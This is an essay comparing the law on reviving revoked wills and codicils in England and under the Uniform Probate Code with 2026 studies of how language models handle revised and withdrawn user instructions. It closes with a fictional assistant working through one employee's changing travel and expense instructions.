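The standard example is *In the Goods of Hodgkinson* (1893). As the case is usually told, a testator left everything to one person, made a second will giving his land to someone else, and later destroyed the second will. The land passed by intestacy rather than to the person named in the first will, which still governed the rest of his property.

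That result follows from two sections of the *Wills Act 1837*. Section 20 allows a later will to revoke an earlier one "or any part thereof", so the gift of land in the first will ended on the day the testator signed the second. Under section 22, a testator can revive a revoked gift, like a revoked will, only by re-executing the will or making a codicil that revives it. Destroying the second will cancels the new gift of the land without restoring the old one, so no will disposes of the land.

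The same rule applies when the second will has no revocation clause. *Legality of Wills*, a New Zealand newspaper report on Papers Past, describes a judge applying it to a second will that revoked the first only by making conflicting gifts.

Revoking a codicil doesn't undo a revival either. In *Kaikhushru Jehangir vs Bai Bachubai Jehangir And Ors* (1948), a woman had revived an old will by codicil and then cancelled the codicil. The Bombay High Court, applying similar Indian provisions, held that the old will stayed in force.

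### The rule Parliament replaced

English law once worked like the override stack, at least for land. *Waking the Dead* (Hirsch 2020), an American law professor's study of revival, traces the change. Until 1837 the common-law courts, which dealt with land, held that destroying a later will automatically revived an earlier one that the testator had left intact. Lord Mansfield reasoned in 1770 that a will has no effect until death, so a second will cancelled before then "is no will at all", and the first stands. On that view, the land in *Hodgkinson* would have gone to the person named in the first will.

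The church courts, which dealt with personal property, thought that a later will revoked an earlier one at once. They heard evidence about whether the testator wanted to revive the earlier will.

The commissioners who advised Parliament on the 1837 Act preferred the common-law rule because they feared fraud. If destroying a later will left the earlier one revoked, a dishonest relative could defeat a genuine will by claiming that the testator had made a later one and torn it up. Parliament enacted the opposite rule and left no record of its reasons. Hirsch doubts that the risk of fraud is much of a reason to prefer either rule, since under the common-law rule the same relative could claim that the later will had been lost rather than destroyed, and so was never revoked.

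A better defence of section 22 is that an old will may no longer suit its maker. Hirsch mentions an American case in which the two wills were made thirty-three years apart. A testator who tears up the later will may have forgotten what the earlier one contained, and requiring a fresh signature makes them look at it again. But this works only if people know a signature is needed, and the forum client evidently did not.

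### Section 2-509 of the Uniform Probate Code

Some American states use the English rule. The West Virginia Legislature's *Revival after revocation* repeats section 22 almost word for word. In 2020, Hirsch counted seventeen states where destroying a later will can never revive an earlier one, and four where it always does. Another fifteen followed section 2-509 of the Uniform Probate Code, which has a different rule for each of three situations.

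If a testator destroys a later will that revoked the whole of an earlier one, a court presumes that the earlier will stays revoked. If the later will revoked only part of the earlier one, as most codicils do, the court presumes that the revoked part takes effect again. Evidence, including the circumstances of the destruction and what the testator said at the time or afterwards, can displace either presumption.

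In the third situation, the testator revokes the later will by making another will, not by destroying it. The earlier will, or the revoked part of it, then stays revoked unless the terms of the newest will show that the testator intended it to take effect; remarks to friends are not enough. This seems reasonable, because someone who is already writing a will can easily add a sentence saying what to revive.

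The Code's original 1969 text presumed against revival whenever the later instrument was destroyed, and the 1990 revision added the different treatment for partial revocation. According to the drafters' comment, a testator who has replaced a whole will knows, or should know, that it no longer has any effect, while one who has added a codicil knows that the will still matters and so presumably wants the original terms back when the codicil is revoked.

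Hirsch finds this reasoning "exquisitely strange". A gift that a codicil has cancelled has no more continuing effect than a will that a later will has cancelled, so the drafters' logic ought to prevent revival in both cases. He adds that what testators "should" know depends on what the rule is, so it can't be a reason for choosing the rule.

His criticism of the drafters' logic is sound, but he gives too little weight to the practical basis for the distinction. Someone who destroys a codicil usually still has a will they regard as theirs, while someone who wrote a complete replacement may have stopped thinking of the old will as theirs years ago. The Code in effect treats a codicil as a removable layer and a complete new will as a rewritten text. The drafters cited no evidence on whether testators see the difference.

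### Martha's house

Martha, who is unmarried and has no children, owns a house worth £300,000 and savings of £100,000 after debts and costs. In 2010 she makes a will leaving everything to her friend Joan. In 2015 she signs a second paper, properly witnessed, that gives the house to her cousin Ellen. In 2018 she tears up the 2015 paper, intending to revoke it, and in 2020 she dies. Her brother Paul would take whatever passes by intestacy. Nobody knows what she wanted to happen to the house when she tore the paper up.

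In England, the 2015 paper ended Joan's right to the house, and tearing it up did not restore that right, so Joan gets the savings and Paul gets the house. Under the Code, the 2015 paper revoked only part of the will, so the court presumes that the revoked part revives and Joan gets everything.

Now suppose the 2015 paper had also included the words "and the rest to Joan". While it was in force, Ellen would still take the house and Joan the savings. But the paper would then dispose of Martha's whole estate, so under section 2-507 a court would presume that she meant it to replace the 2010 will entirely.

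| What the 2015 paper contained | England | Uniform Probate Code |
|---|---|---|
| House to Ellen | Joan £100,000, Paul £300,000 | Joan £400,000 |
| House to Ellen, rest to Joan | Probably Joan £100,000, Paul £300,000 | Paul £400,000 |
| House to Ellen, rest to Joan, "I revoke all former wills" | Paul £400,000 | Paul £400,000 |

The English result in the middle row assumes that a judge would follow *Lemage* and find that only the gifts of the house conflicted. Under the Code, Joan loses £400,000 because of the extra five words, even though Martha named her in both papers. Hirsch uses a similar pair of wills to argue that having to distinguish replacing a will from amending it will produce wasteful litigation. A judge who wanted to help Joan could treat the 2015 paper as a codicil in substance, but would have to explain why a paper disposing of the whole estate was not a replacement.

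If Martha had signed a new will that revoked the original 2015 paper and appointed an executor, Joan would get the house under the Code only if the wording of the new will showed that Martha wanted her to have it. Otherwise, the house would go to Paul, as it would in England.

### Henry Hering's crossed-out codicil

*Estate of Hering* (1980), a California Court of Appeal case, shows how much can be lost if revoking a codicil does not restore the original gifts. In October 1976 Henry Hering signed a will that named Elaine Bockin six times. It gave her his personal effects, rent-free use of premises and the income from a trust, with the trust fund going to the Braille Institute of America when she died. In January 1977 he signed a codicil that replaced her name with Evelyn Salib's in all six places and confirmed the rest of the will.

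That December, with his lawyer present, Hering drew a large X through each page of the codicil and wrote "Revoked" on it, with the date and his name. The lawyer later testified that Hering thought the crosses would reinstate the gifts to Bockin.

The trial judge excluded that testimony and applied a California statute under which revoking a "second will" did not revive the first unless the terms of the revocation showed an intention to revive it. He admitted the will to probate as though it had never named either woman. As a result, five of its seven pages of gifts had no effect, except for the gift to the Braille Institute at the end of the trust.

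The appeal court reversed the decision and restored the will as Hering had first signed it. It held that, at common law, revoking a codicil leaves the will in force as written, and that a statute changes the common law only where the legislature makes that clear. California's statute referred to a second will and did not mention codicils or parts of a will. New York had rewritten its nearly identical statute to cover a will that "revokes or alters" an earlier one, but California had not made that change.

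The Institute pointed out that another Californian statute defined "will" to include a codicil. The court answered by citing *Matter of Simpson*, an 1878 New York decision about a man who left most of his property to his wife, gave about $50,000 to other people by codicil and then revoked the codicil. The judge in that case read a similar definition to mean that a reference to a will covers the will together with its codicils, not that a court may replace the word "will" with "codicil" wherever that would help one side.

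The court also relied on two Californian cases in which a testator made a will, signed a second document with new gifts, and then revoked the second document. In both cases, the earlier will took effect as written. In *Estate of Shute* (1942), the second document had also removed the testator's brother from the residue, and revoking it restored his share.

The court supported its decision by quoting earlier rulings that a will and its codicil are "one in legal effect", but that principle fits the trial judge's result better. If the two papers had become a single text, Bockin's name was already gone from it by December, and crossing out the codicil would only have removed Salib's. The court could restore Bockin's gifts only by treating the codicil as a separate document that left the will's original words intact.

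The outcome still seems right. The codicil did almost nothing except replace one woman with another, and a man who cancels a substitution most likely wants the original person back. In England, section 22 would have prevented that result because it covers "any part" of a will. Under the revised Code, a court would presume it, and Hering's remark to his lawyer would be good evidence that the presumption was correct.

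### When a lost will turns up

Evidence matters most when the later will replaced the whole of the earlier one, because the Code's presumption is then against revival. Hirsch cites several cases, including the Minnesota Supreme Court's 1981 decision in *Estate of Boysen*, in which the testator revoked a later will soon after finding an earlier one they had believed lost. He thinks a court can infer from that sequence that the testator wanted to revive the earlier will.

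The inference is strong if the testator wrote the second will only because the first was missing, since finding the first removes the reason for the second. It is weaker if the second will made different gifts, because the testator had evidently reconsidered. Section 22 would prevent any of this from reviving the original in England, however clear the sequence of events. A court might instead save the later will through dependent relative revocation, which treats its destruction as conditional on the earlier will being revived.

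Hirsch lists other facts that could help a court decide whether the testator wanted the earlier will back. A testator who keeps an old will among valuable papers may well think it still works, though some people keep one as a model for the next. One man revoked his new will on the day he made it and said he would keep the old one. By contrast, a marriage, a divorce or the birth of a child since the earlier will makes it less likely that the testator wanted it back.

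Hirsch gives no weight to a testator's plan to write another will. Some courts have taken such a plan as a sign that the testator had rejected the original, but he points out that it equally suggests the testator did not want to die intestate.

### What 2,055 people expected

Many cases have no useful evidence, so the presumption determines who inherits. Hirsch argues that the presumption should match what most people think will happen when they destroy a later will, because fewer of them will then make mistakes. He did not ask people which result they wanted. Nobody can sensibly choose between intestacy and an earlier will without knowing what the will contains.

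In October 2017 a polling firm put his first question to 1,046 people. It asked them to imagine that they had made a will, written a new one a few years later after changing their minds about some things, and then destroyed the new one because they disliked it, without ever destroying the original. Asked what would govern their estate, 74.2 per cent chose the original will and 25.8 per cent chose "no effective will".

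About a fifth of the respondents said they knew the law, roughly half said they had made a logical assumption, and the rest had guessed. Leaving out the guessers raised the share expecting revival to 76.9 per cent. Among those who said they knew the law, 70.2 per cent expected revival, although most states presumed against it for two successive wills.

A second firm surveyed 1,009 people in August 2019 about a codicil. A will left everything to Mary, a later document amended it to give Sam $1,000, and the testator then destroyed the amendment. Respondents chose whether Mary would receive the whole estate or all but $1,000, which would go to the testator's closest relatives. The second answer is the English rule, and 24.6 per cent chose it. The other 75.4 per cent thought Mary would receive everything.

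Hirsch had expected a larger majority for the codicil than for the second will, but the two figures are almost the same. This undermines the Code drafters' assumption that testators see the two situations differently. He recommends a presumption of revival in both situations, which contrary evidence could rebut. No state had that exact combination when he wrote.

He also suggests that lawmakers could require clear and convincing evidence to displace the presumption, and explains why using Bayes's theorem, a formula for combining a starting probability with new evidence. Suppose 100 testators have each destroyed a later will, and 75 of them expected the earlier one to revive. Evidence that is right two times out of three will correctly point against revival for about 17 of the 25 who did not expect it, but wrongly for 25 of the 75 who did. So when a court sees such evidence against revival,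 there is only a 40 per cent chance that it is correct. The evidence has to be right three times out of four before the chances are even.

The arithmetic is correct, but the survey it relies on is weak evidence of what real testators intended. Respondents gave their view of the law about wills they had never made. A man who tears up a will because he has fallen out with its main beneficiary may have no view about what replaces it. People whose wills end up in court may also differ from an online panel, especially if a lawyer advised them.

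The wording may have raised the figures too. The first question reminded people that they had never destroyed the original will, but did not mention that the new one had revoked it. Many wills contain a clause revoking all earlier ones, and some respondents might have answered differently if they had seen that clause. Hirsch would reply that such clauses are boilerplate, which clients seldom choose and may not remember. In the second survey, the alternative to revival was a $1,000 windfall for relatives mentioned in neither document, and respondents may have thought that too odd to be the law.

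None of these problems gives lawmakers a reason to prefer the presumption against revival, which has no comparable evidence behind it. But they do weaken the case for a stricter standard of proof, because that case depends on how large a majority of testators expect revival, as well as on whether most do. If only 55 of the 100 testators had expected revival, evidence that was right two times out of three would be enough to show that a particular testator probably had not expected it.

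## Experiments on language models given revised and withdrawn instructions

Five studies from the second half of 2026 tested what language models do when a later instruction changes an earlier one. In each study, the researchers prepared a series of instructions whose final meaning they had fixed in advance, gave it to a model and used a program to check the result.

These experiments can show whether a model follows a series of instructions as reliably as it follows a consolidated text, and how often it keeps obeying an instruction the user has withdrawn. The researchers decided the right answer beforehand, so the experiments can't settle how anyone should read an unclear series. None of the researchers compares the instructions to wills, so any parallel with probate goes beyond their work.

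### One specification reached by five routes

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs the code in a software project. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents do equally well when given the same requirements in different ways. They took five changes from public software projects and set a fixed list of behaviours that each finished program must show. In one task, the program must report an error if a required secret (a stored password or key) is missing, and return a default value or nothing if an optional one is missing.

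Each task has five versions, all of which end with the same requirements in force. The direct version states the requirements once, the second states them twice, and the third spreads them over several messages. In the fourth, the user asks for the old behaviour and then replaces it. In the fifth, the user makes a temporary request and then cancels it. The agent received the complete history before it wrote any code, so its position was much like that of an executor who finds all the testator's papers together.

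Wu and colleagues tested seven models, including Qwen3.7-Max, Kimi-K2.7-Code and GPT-5.4-Mini. They ran each in two agent programs and repeated every version three times.

On average, the history made almost no difference. Agents succeeded on 78.8 per cent of the direct versions and 78.7 per cent of the other four. They succeeded slightly more often, 81.1 per cent of the time, when the user had replaced an earlier request.

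Individual results were less consistent. In 100 cases, an agent succeeded on the direct version and produced a scorable result on each of the other four. In 35 of those cases, it failed at least one of the four. For example, one agent working on the secrets task kept the behaviour the user had replaced.

The figure of 35 may partly reflect chance, because an agent's work varies from run to run even when its instructions are identical. An agent that failed one run in ten at random would fail at least one of four further runs about 34 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this randomness, but they give no comparable figure for repeated runs of the direct version.

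The failure counts also suggest that withdrawn instructions were not the main problem. Agents failed 19 times when the requirements were simply stated twice, 13 times after a cancellation, 11 times when the requirements were spread out and 8 times after an explicit replacement. If agents had trouble working out which requests were still in force, replacements and cancellations should have caused the most failures. There were only five tasks, so the order could easily change with more, but these results give little reason to think that such agents misread a clear replacement.

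### Changing a detail and changing the task

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), Tack, Laban and Neville tested large language models (LLMs) on conversations in which the user's request develops. They took test problems with known answers, made each one the end of a conversation and invented the messages leading up to it.

The request can develop in three ways. The user can add a detail, such as being vegan. They can revise a detail, such as changing the restaurant's location from New York to Brooklyn. Or they can switch tasks, from finding a restaurant to booking a table, and some earlier details carry over.

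The researchers tested nine models, including GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT 5.5's score on school mathematics fell from 99.0 to 80.5 per cent when a single conversation included two changes of each kind. The researchers also tested each kind of change separately. The table gives GPT 5.5's percentage of correct answers.

| Subject | Task in one message | Two details revised | Two switches of task |
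|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99.0 | 97.0 | 87.5 |
| Database queries | 80.0 | 77.0 | 65.0 |
| Search | 65.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 |
| Software | 86.0 | 90.0 | 82.0 |

Revising a detail of a task is like the codicil that expressly replaced Anna's £10,000 with £5,000. GPT 5.5 performed almost as well on tasks revised this way as on tasks stated once. Its score fell by two to four points in three subjects and rose by four in software, where the test had only 50 problems.

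Switching tasks lowered GPT 5.5's scores much more in mathematics and database queries. After a switch, the model has to work out which earlier details still apply, which is closer to the Uniform Probate Code's question of whether a later will replaces or supplements an earlier one. In search, however, its score fell most, from 65 to 46 per cent, when the user supplied details gradually without revising anything.

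Three of the nine models scored zero on the software problems when all three kinds of change occurred together. These scores are weak evidence of how the models read instructions. Tack and colleagues explain that several agents used up their allowance of tool calls, the steps in which an agent searches files or runs code.

The researchers also tried restating the user's full current request in every message. After two switches, this raised GPT 5.5's database score from 65 to 75 per cent, still below the 80 per cent it scored when the whole task came in one message. The earlier messages were still in the conversation, so the model could still draw on them.

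### A change the user considers and rejects

People sometimes suggest a change and then decide against it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Intent-Eval, a set of 414 tasks that test how models handle this in mathematics, programming, database queries and the use of software tools.

In one task a chef buys 4 bags of onions, each bag weighs 50 pounds, and a pound costs $1.50. The model must say how much the chef spent. Another language model plays the user and supplies the facts one message at a time. Once the user has given the number of bags, the conversation continues in one of four ways. The scores are averages over all the tasks and eight models, which ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

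| What the user does next | Correct answer for the onions | Average score on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on with the task | $300 | 55.4% |
| Asks two questions about the number of bags | $300 | 51.0% |
| Suggests 2 bags, then accepts the change | $150 | 49.9% |
| Suggests 2 bags, then rejects the change | $300 | 47.4% |

A rejected suggestion never takes effect, like the gift in Charles Kuralt's letter if he was only announcing a will he meant to make. Yet compared with two neutral questions, a rejected suggestion lowered scores by 3.6 points and an accepted one by 1.1. This is the fairest comparison because all three interruptions add two messages from the user.

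Chen and colleagues also gave the models each task in a single message. The models scored 91.7 per cent on the original tasks and 90.9 per cent on the revised ones, so the revised tasks were not noticeably harder. When the message also included a suggested change and the user's decision on it, the average fell to 85.1 per cent if the user accepted the change and 84.2 per cent if the user rejected it, so the models made more errors even without a long conversation.

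Some of those errors may come from the wording. In the single-message version of the onion task, the user says the chef bought 4 bags, mentions a last-minute thought, and continues, "The chef bought 2 bags of onions. Okay, let's do that." The researchers treat the 2 bags as replacing the 4, which gives $150. But the words could also mean the chef bought 2 more, for a total of $450. Joseph Henderson's codicil left the same doubt about his nieces' legacies. The version with several messages is clearer because the user calls the new number an alternative.

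Spreading a task over several messages lowered the average score by 36 points before anybody suggested a change. This figure needs some caution because something in the set-up may have limited what any model could achieve on the database tasks. Five of the eight models scored between 42 and 43 per cent on those tasks in conversation, although all five had scored above 92 per cent when they received the same tasks in one message. Models of such different ability would be unlikely to score so alike by chance. This matters less for comparing the four kinds of conversation, which share the same set-up.

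To find out why models failed after a suggested change, the researchers pooled results from ten models and looked at tasks that a model had solved without interruption but failed after such a change. After a rejection, 446 of the 748 new errors (59.6 per cent) contained the rejected content. After an acceptance, 201 of the 649 new errors (31.0 per cent) contained the requirement that the user had replaced.

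In one case, the user suggested raising a worker's pay to $0.90 per task and then rejected the idea. GPT-5.6-Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead of $6. In another, the user accepted a change that raised a car payment from 20 to 21 per cent of a pay cheque, but Claude Sonnet 5 kept it at 20 per cent.

Those two errors are hard to explain any other way, but the percentages are weaker evidence. The automatic check counts old content wherever it appears in an answer, including in an explanation. It would count an answer in which the model correctly said it was ignoring the suggestion of 2 bags and then made an unrelated arithmetic mistake. It would help to know how often correct answers contain the same content.

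The effect also varied widely between models. Judging by the individual scores, a rejected suggestion lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 19 points compared with an uninterrupted conversation, GPT-5.6-Luna's by about 9, Claude Sonnet 5's by about 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by about 2. Repeated rejections lowered scores further for four of the smaller models, which lost an average of 20.8 points after four suggestions and four rejections, compared with 8.1 points after four rounds of neutral questions.

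### Relapse and the number of instructions

A suggestion the user rejects was never in force, so following it is not quite relapse. Researchers who study changing instructions have not always measured relapse. SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark by Canaverde and colleagues, includes changes to requirements during a conversation. But as Zhu points out in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?* (2026), it scores only compliance with the current requirements. A model could in principle do well on such a test while still doing something the user had told it to stop.

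Zhu built a test of relapse from 67 short programming tasks. The user describes a program and asks for several extra helper functions, which can be empty. After one or two unrelated requests, the user names one of the helpers and tells the model not to define it any more. The model then writes the program, and a checker searches the program for the cancelled helper.

The main model was Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, or learned numbers. It relapsed 1.1 per cent of the time when the user had asked for two helpers, 23.8 per cent with five and 40.3 per cent with eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2.7-Code, never relapsed in about 600 attempts each.

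This kind of relapse probably occurs because a small model facing eight nearly identical requests copies the whole list and fails to leave out the cancelled item. In one program, the model wrote the cancelled helper and described it in a comment as "no longer needed". Habit does not explain the relapse, because the model had not written any of the helpers before the user cancelled one. A long delay is not necessary either, since Qwen3-8B still relapsed 30.4 per cent of the time with eight helpers when the cancellation followed immediately.

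### Recording the withdrawal or removing the instruction

Zhu's system for preventing relapse, ReBIND, keeps a ledger of the user's instructions outside the model. Each entry comes with a small program that checks whether the model has complied. When the user withdraws an instruction, its entry stays in the ledger but is marked as withdrawn with what Zhu calls a tombstone. The system then compiles the instructions still in force into a numbered list. The model receives this list instead of the conversation, so its input doesn't include the withdrawn instruction.

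Zhu compared this with simply adding a short note to the conversation:

| What Qwen3-8B received | Relapse |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 13.5% |
| The conversation and an irrelevant note | 14.0% |
| The conversation and a note that the user had revoked the requirement | 8.7% |
| The conversation and a note that the helper was no longer needed, with an instruction to define no unnecessary helpers | 4.7% |
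| The compiled list | 0% |

The irrelevant note, about document numbering, did not reduce relapse, so adding just any sentence is not enough. Mentioning the withdrawal had a modest benefit, which is somewhat uncertain because one statistical test gave a borderline result after Zhu corrected for making two comparisons. The more effective note recorded the withdrawal and also gave the model a new rule against unnecessary helpers.

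The result for the compiled list is less surprising than it looks, because the list does not mention the cancelled helper and so almost nothing prompts the model to write it. However, the checker could not read 6.0 per cent of the programs written with the compiled list, compared with 0.2 per cent of those written with the conversation alone. Zhu left unreadable programs out of the relapse rate, but the compiled list would still have done better if they had all counted as relapses.

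A ledger works only if somebody knows which instruction the user has withdrawn. That was easy in Zhu's test, where the user always names the helper. It would have been much harder with John Hicks's vague codicil, because anyone compiling a consolidated text would first have had to decide whether his wife kept the house.

### A reminder that made relapse worse

*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) studies relapse on formatting rules, such as writing in capitals, avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. Scripted users add, change and withdraw these rules over four to eight messages, sometimes asking about something unrelated in between. The paper measures the share of withdrawn rules that a response still follows, excluding rules that responses often satisfy by accident.

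Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct relapsed at a rate of 13.0 per cent in 300 conversations without help. With an accurate list of the rules in force before every user message, the rate was 14.8 per cent, which was not clearly different. When the list also named the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, the rate rose to 38.0 per cent.

Naming the withdrawn instruction reduced relapse in Zhu's experiment but nearly tripled it here. Varshney and Yadav think the cause is priming, meaning that any prominent mention of a withdrawn rule, even a negative one, makes a small model more likely to follow it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu's note also named the cancelled helper and reduced relapse in a model of about the same size.

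Repetition may explain part of the difference. Zhu added one sentence about one helper, and the model then wrote one program. Varshney and Yadav repeated their list before every message, so a rule the user withdrew early in a long conversation could have appeared half a dozen times.

The form of the reminder may matter too. Zhu told the model in a sentence that a particular requirement had been revoked. Varshney and Yadav gave their model a list of rules to follow and another of rules not to follow, and if it gave too little weight to the second heading, it would treat the withdrawn rules as current. Their model had also often followed a rule in its earlier replies, which remained in the context. Naming the rule again may have led the model to copy those replies, whereas Zhu's model had written nothing it could copy.

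These explanations are guesses. The two experiments also used different models, languages and kinds of instruction, and neither varied these one at a time. A good test would put Zhu's single sentence in Varshney and Yadav's conversations, and their repeated list in Zhu's.

Naming withdrawn rules does not always do harm, even in a small model. Varshney and Yadav trained one version of Llama to list both the current and the withdrawn rules before replying, and another to list only the current ones. The version that listed both went back to following withdrawn rules no more often than the other.

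Together, the studies suggest that a consolidated text works best when it replaces the old instructions instead of accompanying them. Relapse disappeared in Zhu's experiment, where the model no longer saw the conversation. Relapse hardly changed when Varshney and Yadav left the conversation in place and added an accurate list, although the list raised compliance with the current rules from 79.9 to 87.7 per cent. Restating requests within a conversation, as Tack and colleagues did, also recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Small models disregard withdrawn instructions they can still see much less reliably than an executor disregards a revoked codicil.

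Removing the old conversation makes a mistake in the consolidated text hard to notice. Zhu's ledger partly avoids this problem by keeping the withdrawn entries where the system can access them but the model can't.

### Tracking a rule and obeying it

Varshney and Yadav wanted a model that could work without an outside ledger. When they asked an untrained Llama to write its own list of current and withdrawn rules, the list was exactly right only 0.3 per cent of the time, and relapse rose from 10.9 to 16.2 per cent.

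They then trained it to keep the list, using conversations in which it had listed the rules correctly and followed them. The trained model's list was exactly right in 92 per cent of its replies on the kinds of rule it had practised, and in 51 per cent on a broader test that included unfamiliar kinds. Yet relapse on the practised rules was 25.8 per cent, compared with 11.0 per cent for the untrained model, and the trained model could correctly list a rule as withdrawn and then follow it in the same reply.

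The researchers attribute this to training the model only on good replies, which taught it to follow rules but did not penalize it for following withdrawn ones. They therefore added a second stage that trained the model to prefer the better of two replies. In most pairs, one reply followed a withdrawn rule and the other did not.

Relapse on the practised rules fell to 4.2 per cent, while the accuracy of the list barely changed, at 89 per cent. This is good evidence that tracking instructions and obeying them are separate skills. When the researchers used only pairs about rules still in force, relapse went up. The training lowered the model's score on a standard test of following instructions in a single message, from 72.5 to 66.0 per cent.

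For the other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first stage of training left the relapse rate on the broader test almost unchanged, at 22.0 per cent compared with 23.0 per cent before. The second stage reduced it to 14.4 per cent. The large increase in relapse that came with better tracking may therefore be specific to Llama.

Chen and colleagues tried a different kind of training. They gave one copy of a model the whole conversation and another copy a single message stating only the task still in force, then trained the first to match the second. In effect, the copy reading the series of instructions learned from the copy reading a consolidated text. Average accuracy across four of the smaller models rose by 10.8 points. But after a rejected suggestion, the method did no better than ordinary training on correct answers, scoring 38.6 per cent against 39.1 per cent for ordinary training.

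Models can also lose track of the current request. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current request in the mathematics conversations, it was right 96 per cent of the time after two revisions but only 82 per cent after two switches of task. This model's main difficulty was identifying what the user wanted after the task had changed.

A small model may correctly repeat its current instructions and then not follow them, whereas a person who correctly listed a legacy as revoked would hardly go on to pay it. It is therefore better for a principal to check what an assistant does than to rely on asking it to repeat its instructions.

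### Stronger models and less tidy instructions

The high relapse rates all come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Zhu found no relapse in two stronger models. Varshney and Yadav tested no larger models, so their finding that a list of withdrawn rules makes relapse worse may not apply to stronger ones. None of the five studies tested the most capable models of autumn 2026.

Stronger models are not necessarily immune. Zhu's test involves adding or omitting an empty function, which is about as simple as an instruction can be. GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 still used inactive figures in Chen and colleagues' arithmetic problems, where an old number can remain in a calculation that the model has already begun.

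The five studies also leave out the question that has caused most of the trouble in probate, which is how much of the earlier text a later one displaces. Chen and colleagues required every change to specify what it replaced. Varshney and Yadav allowed only one rule of each kind at a time, so a second word limit replaced the first. Neither test could include the two food bank instructions, for £50 and then £20 a month, unless the researchers first decided whether the second payment replaced the first or added to it.

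Wu and colleagues met this problem while preparing their histories. Their reviewers found four in which the user restated only some of the requirements, and a reader could have thought this narrowed the ones left out. The same doubt arose over Dora's gift in the example of Grace's two wills. The researchers rewrote the four histories to remove the doubt, which was sensible because the test needed one right answer, but they didn't learn how the agents would have read the originals.

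The studies also don't test whether a model restores an old instruction when the user withdraws the one that replaced it. Varshney and Yadav's scoring assumes that it shouldn't. Suppose a user asks a model to end every reply with "Best wishes", changes this to "Kind regards" and then withdraws that rule. Both phrases count as withdrawn, and a model that goes back to "Best wishes" counts as relapsing unless the user has asked for it again. This matches the English rule on revival, but most people in Hirsch's surveys expected an earlier will or gift to return.

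The users in these experiments were scripts or language models following scripts. Real users contradict themselves, forget what they asked for and return to a subject after months, but the longest conversations in Varshney and Yadav's tests had eight user messages. Researchers could use a survey like Hirsch's to ask people what they meant when they gave an assistant two overlapping instructions.

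A model also gets no credit in these tests for asking what the user meant. In Zhu's, the model can only write the program, and in Intent-Eval only the final answer counts.

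## One history of instructions read by three rules

The researchers who tested models on changing instructions fixed the right answer in advance, but most people's instructions have no answer key. Nadia, a fictional sales director, gives her AI assistant standing instructions in January to book economy flights, spend no more than $500 on any one booking, and send her an expenses report every Friday, copied to "my manager". Her manager is Victor.

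Over the next eight months she sends six messages:

- **February:** "Move the reports to Monday."
- **March:** "Flights over eight hours can be business class."
- **April:** She pastes in her finance department's template for laying out receipts. Its last line reads, "This replaces all previous instructions."
- **May:** "I may raise the limit to $800."
- **June:** "Drop the change I made about flights."
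- **September**, a week after Priya replaces Victor as her manager: "Send the report as a PDF. Keep everything else as it is."

The assistant could treat these messages as an override stack or give them an integrated reading. It could also keep a consolidated text, rewriting the whole brief after each message and following only the newest version. It would still have to decide what each message meant, and that decision would then replace Nadia's own words.

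Each message raises a problem that a probate court has faced, though the comparison is again only an analogy.

### From February to September

All three rules move the report to Monday in February. Whether Victor still gets his copy is less obvious. An integrated reader would still send it, because a change of day doesn't conflict with sending him a copy. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (1939) reasoned in a similar way about a man whom a codicil named in one paragraph but not in the next. If the testatrix had meant to change his annuity, the court thought, she would have named him there too. Nadia was likewise thinking about the report when she moved it, and she could easily have mentioned Victor. Under the stack rule, Victor keeps his copy if the February layer covers only the day, but loses it if the layer covers "the report".

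The March message is harder because of the $500 spending limit. A business-class ticket for a nine-hour flight might cost $2,400. The assistant could technically obey both instructions by booking business class whenever it costs $500 or less, but that would almost never happen, and Nadia presumably wanted her message to have some effect. Robert Black's codicil caused the same problem because it changed the gifts but left "fifty-two parts" unchanged. Someone writing a consolidated text has to decide whether the limit still applies to long flights, and Nadia didn't say.

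The April template does the most damage under the stack because it is the newest layer and its wording covers everything. The receipts layout becomes the only instruction in force, and the $500 limit disappears. An integrated reader can ask who wrote that wording and why. The finance department probably meant to replace its own older templates.

English judges have disregarded a revocation clause that was included in a will by accident. The High Court's *Lamothe v Lamothe & Ors* (2006) describes *In the Goods of Oswald* (1874), in which a woman left a will, two codicils and a later will that revoked the earlier papers. Nobody had told the drafter to include the revocation clause, nobody had read the later will to the woman, and she did not know the clause was there. Sir James Hannen admitted all four documents to probate without the clause.

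Mrs Lamothe made one will in England and a later one in Dominica, which revoked "all former wills". Her daughter argued that the court should go only by the words. The judge held that revocation requires an intention to revoke as well as an act, and that he had to consider the evidence of what Mrs Lamothe intended. Nadia's case is easier because she only pasted the sentence and never signed it. If she had typed it herself above a new brief, it would take effect under all three rules.

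Suppose she notices the line later that day and deletes it. Under the stack, all her earlier instructions take effect again at once. If the assistant had kept only a consolidated text, already cut down to the receipts layout, deleting the line would not restore them.

In May, the limit should stay at $500 under every rule, because Nadia has only said what she might do. Charles Kuralt's letter about calling a lawyer raised the same doubt, although the Montana courts eventually treated it as a gift. The rule that protects clear gifts from doubtful codicils, which the court repeated in *Frechie's Estate*, would also keep the limit at $500. But a crude version of the stack that uses the latest message containing a figure for the limit would produce $800. A consolidated text could end up with the same mistake in two steps, if one version said "$500, possibly $800" and a later one shortened that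 to "$800".

On the stack reading, the June message removes the March layer, so the January rule covers every flight again. Under the English rule applied in *Hodgkinson*, revoking a later gift does not restore the earlier one, so long flights would have no rule, an absurd result for someone's travel. An integrated reader can avoid that result by treating the March message as an exception to January's economy rule, which applies in full once the exception is gone.

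With a consolidated text, the result may depend on how the assistant worded the March version. If it wrote "economy, except on flights over eight hours", it can delete the exception. If it wrote one line for short flights and another for long ones, deleting the second leaves no instruction for long flights, and only an older version would show what the earlier instruction was.

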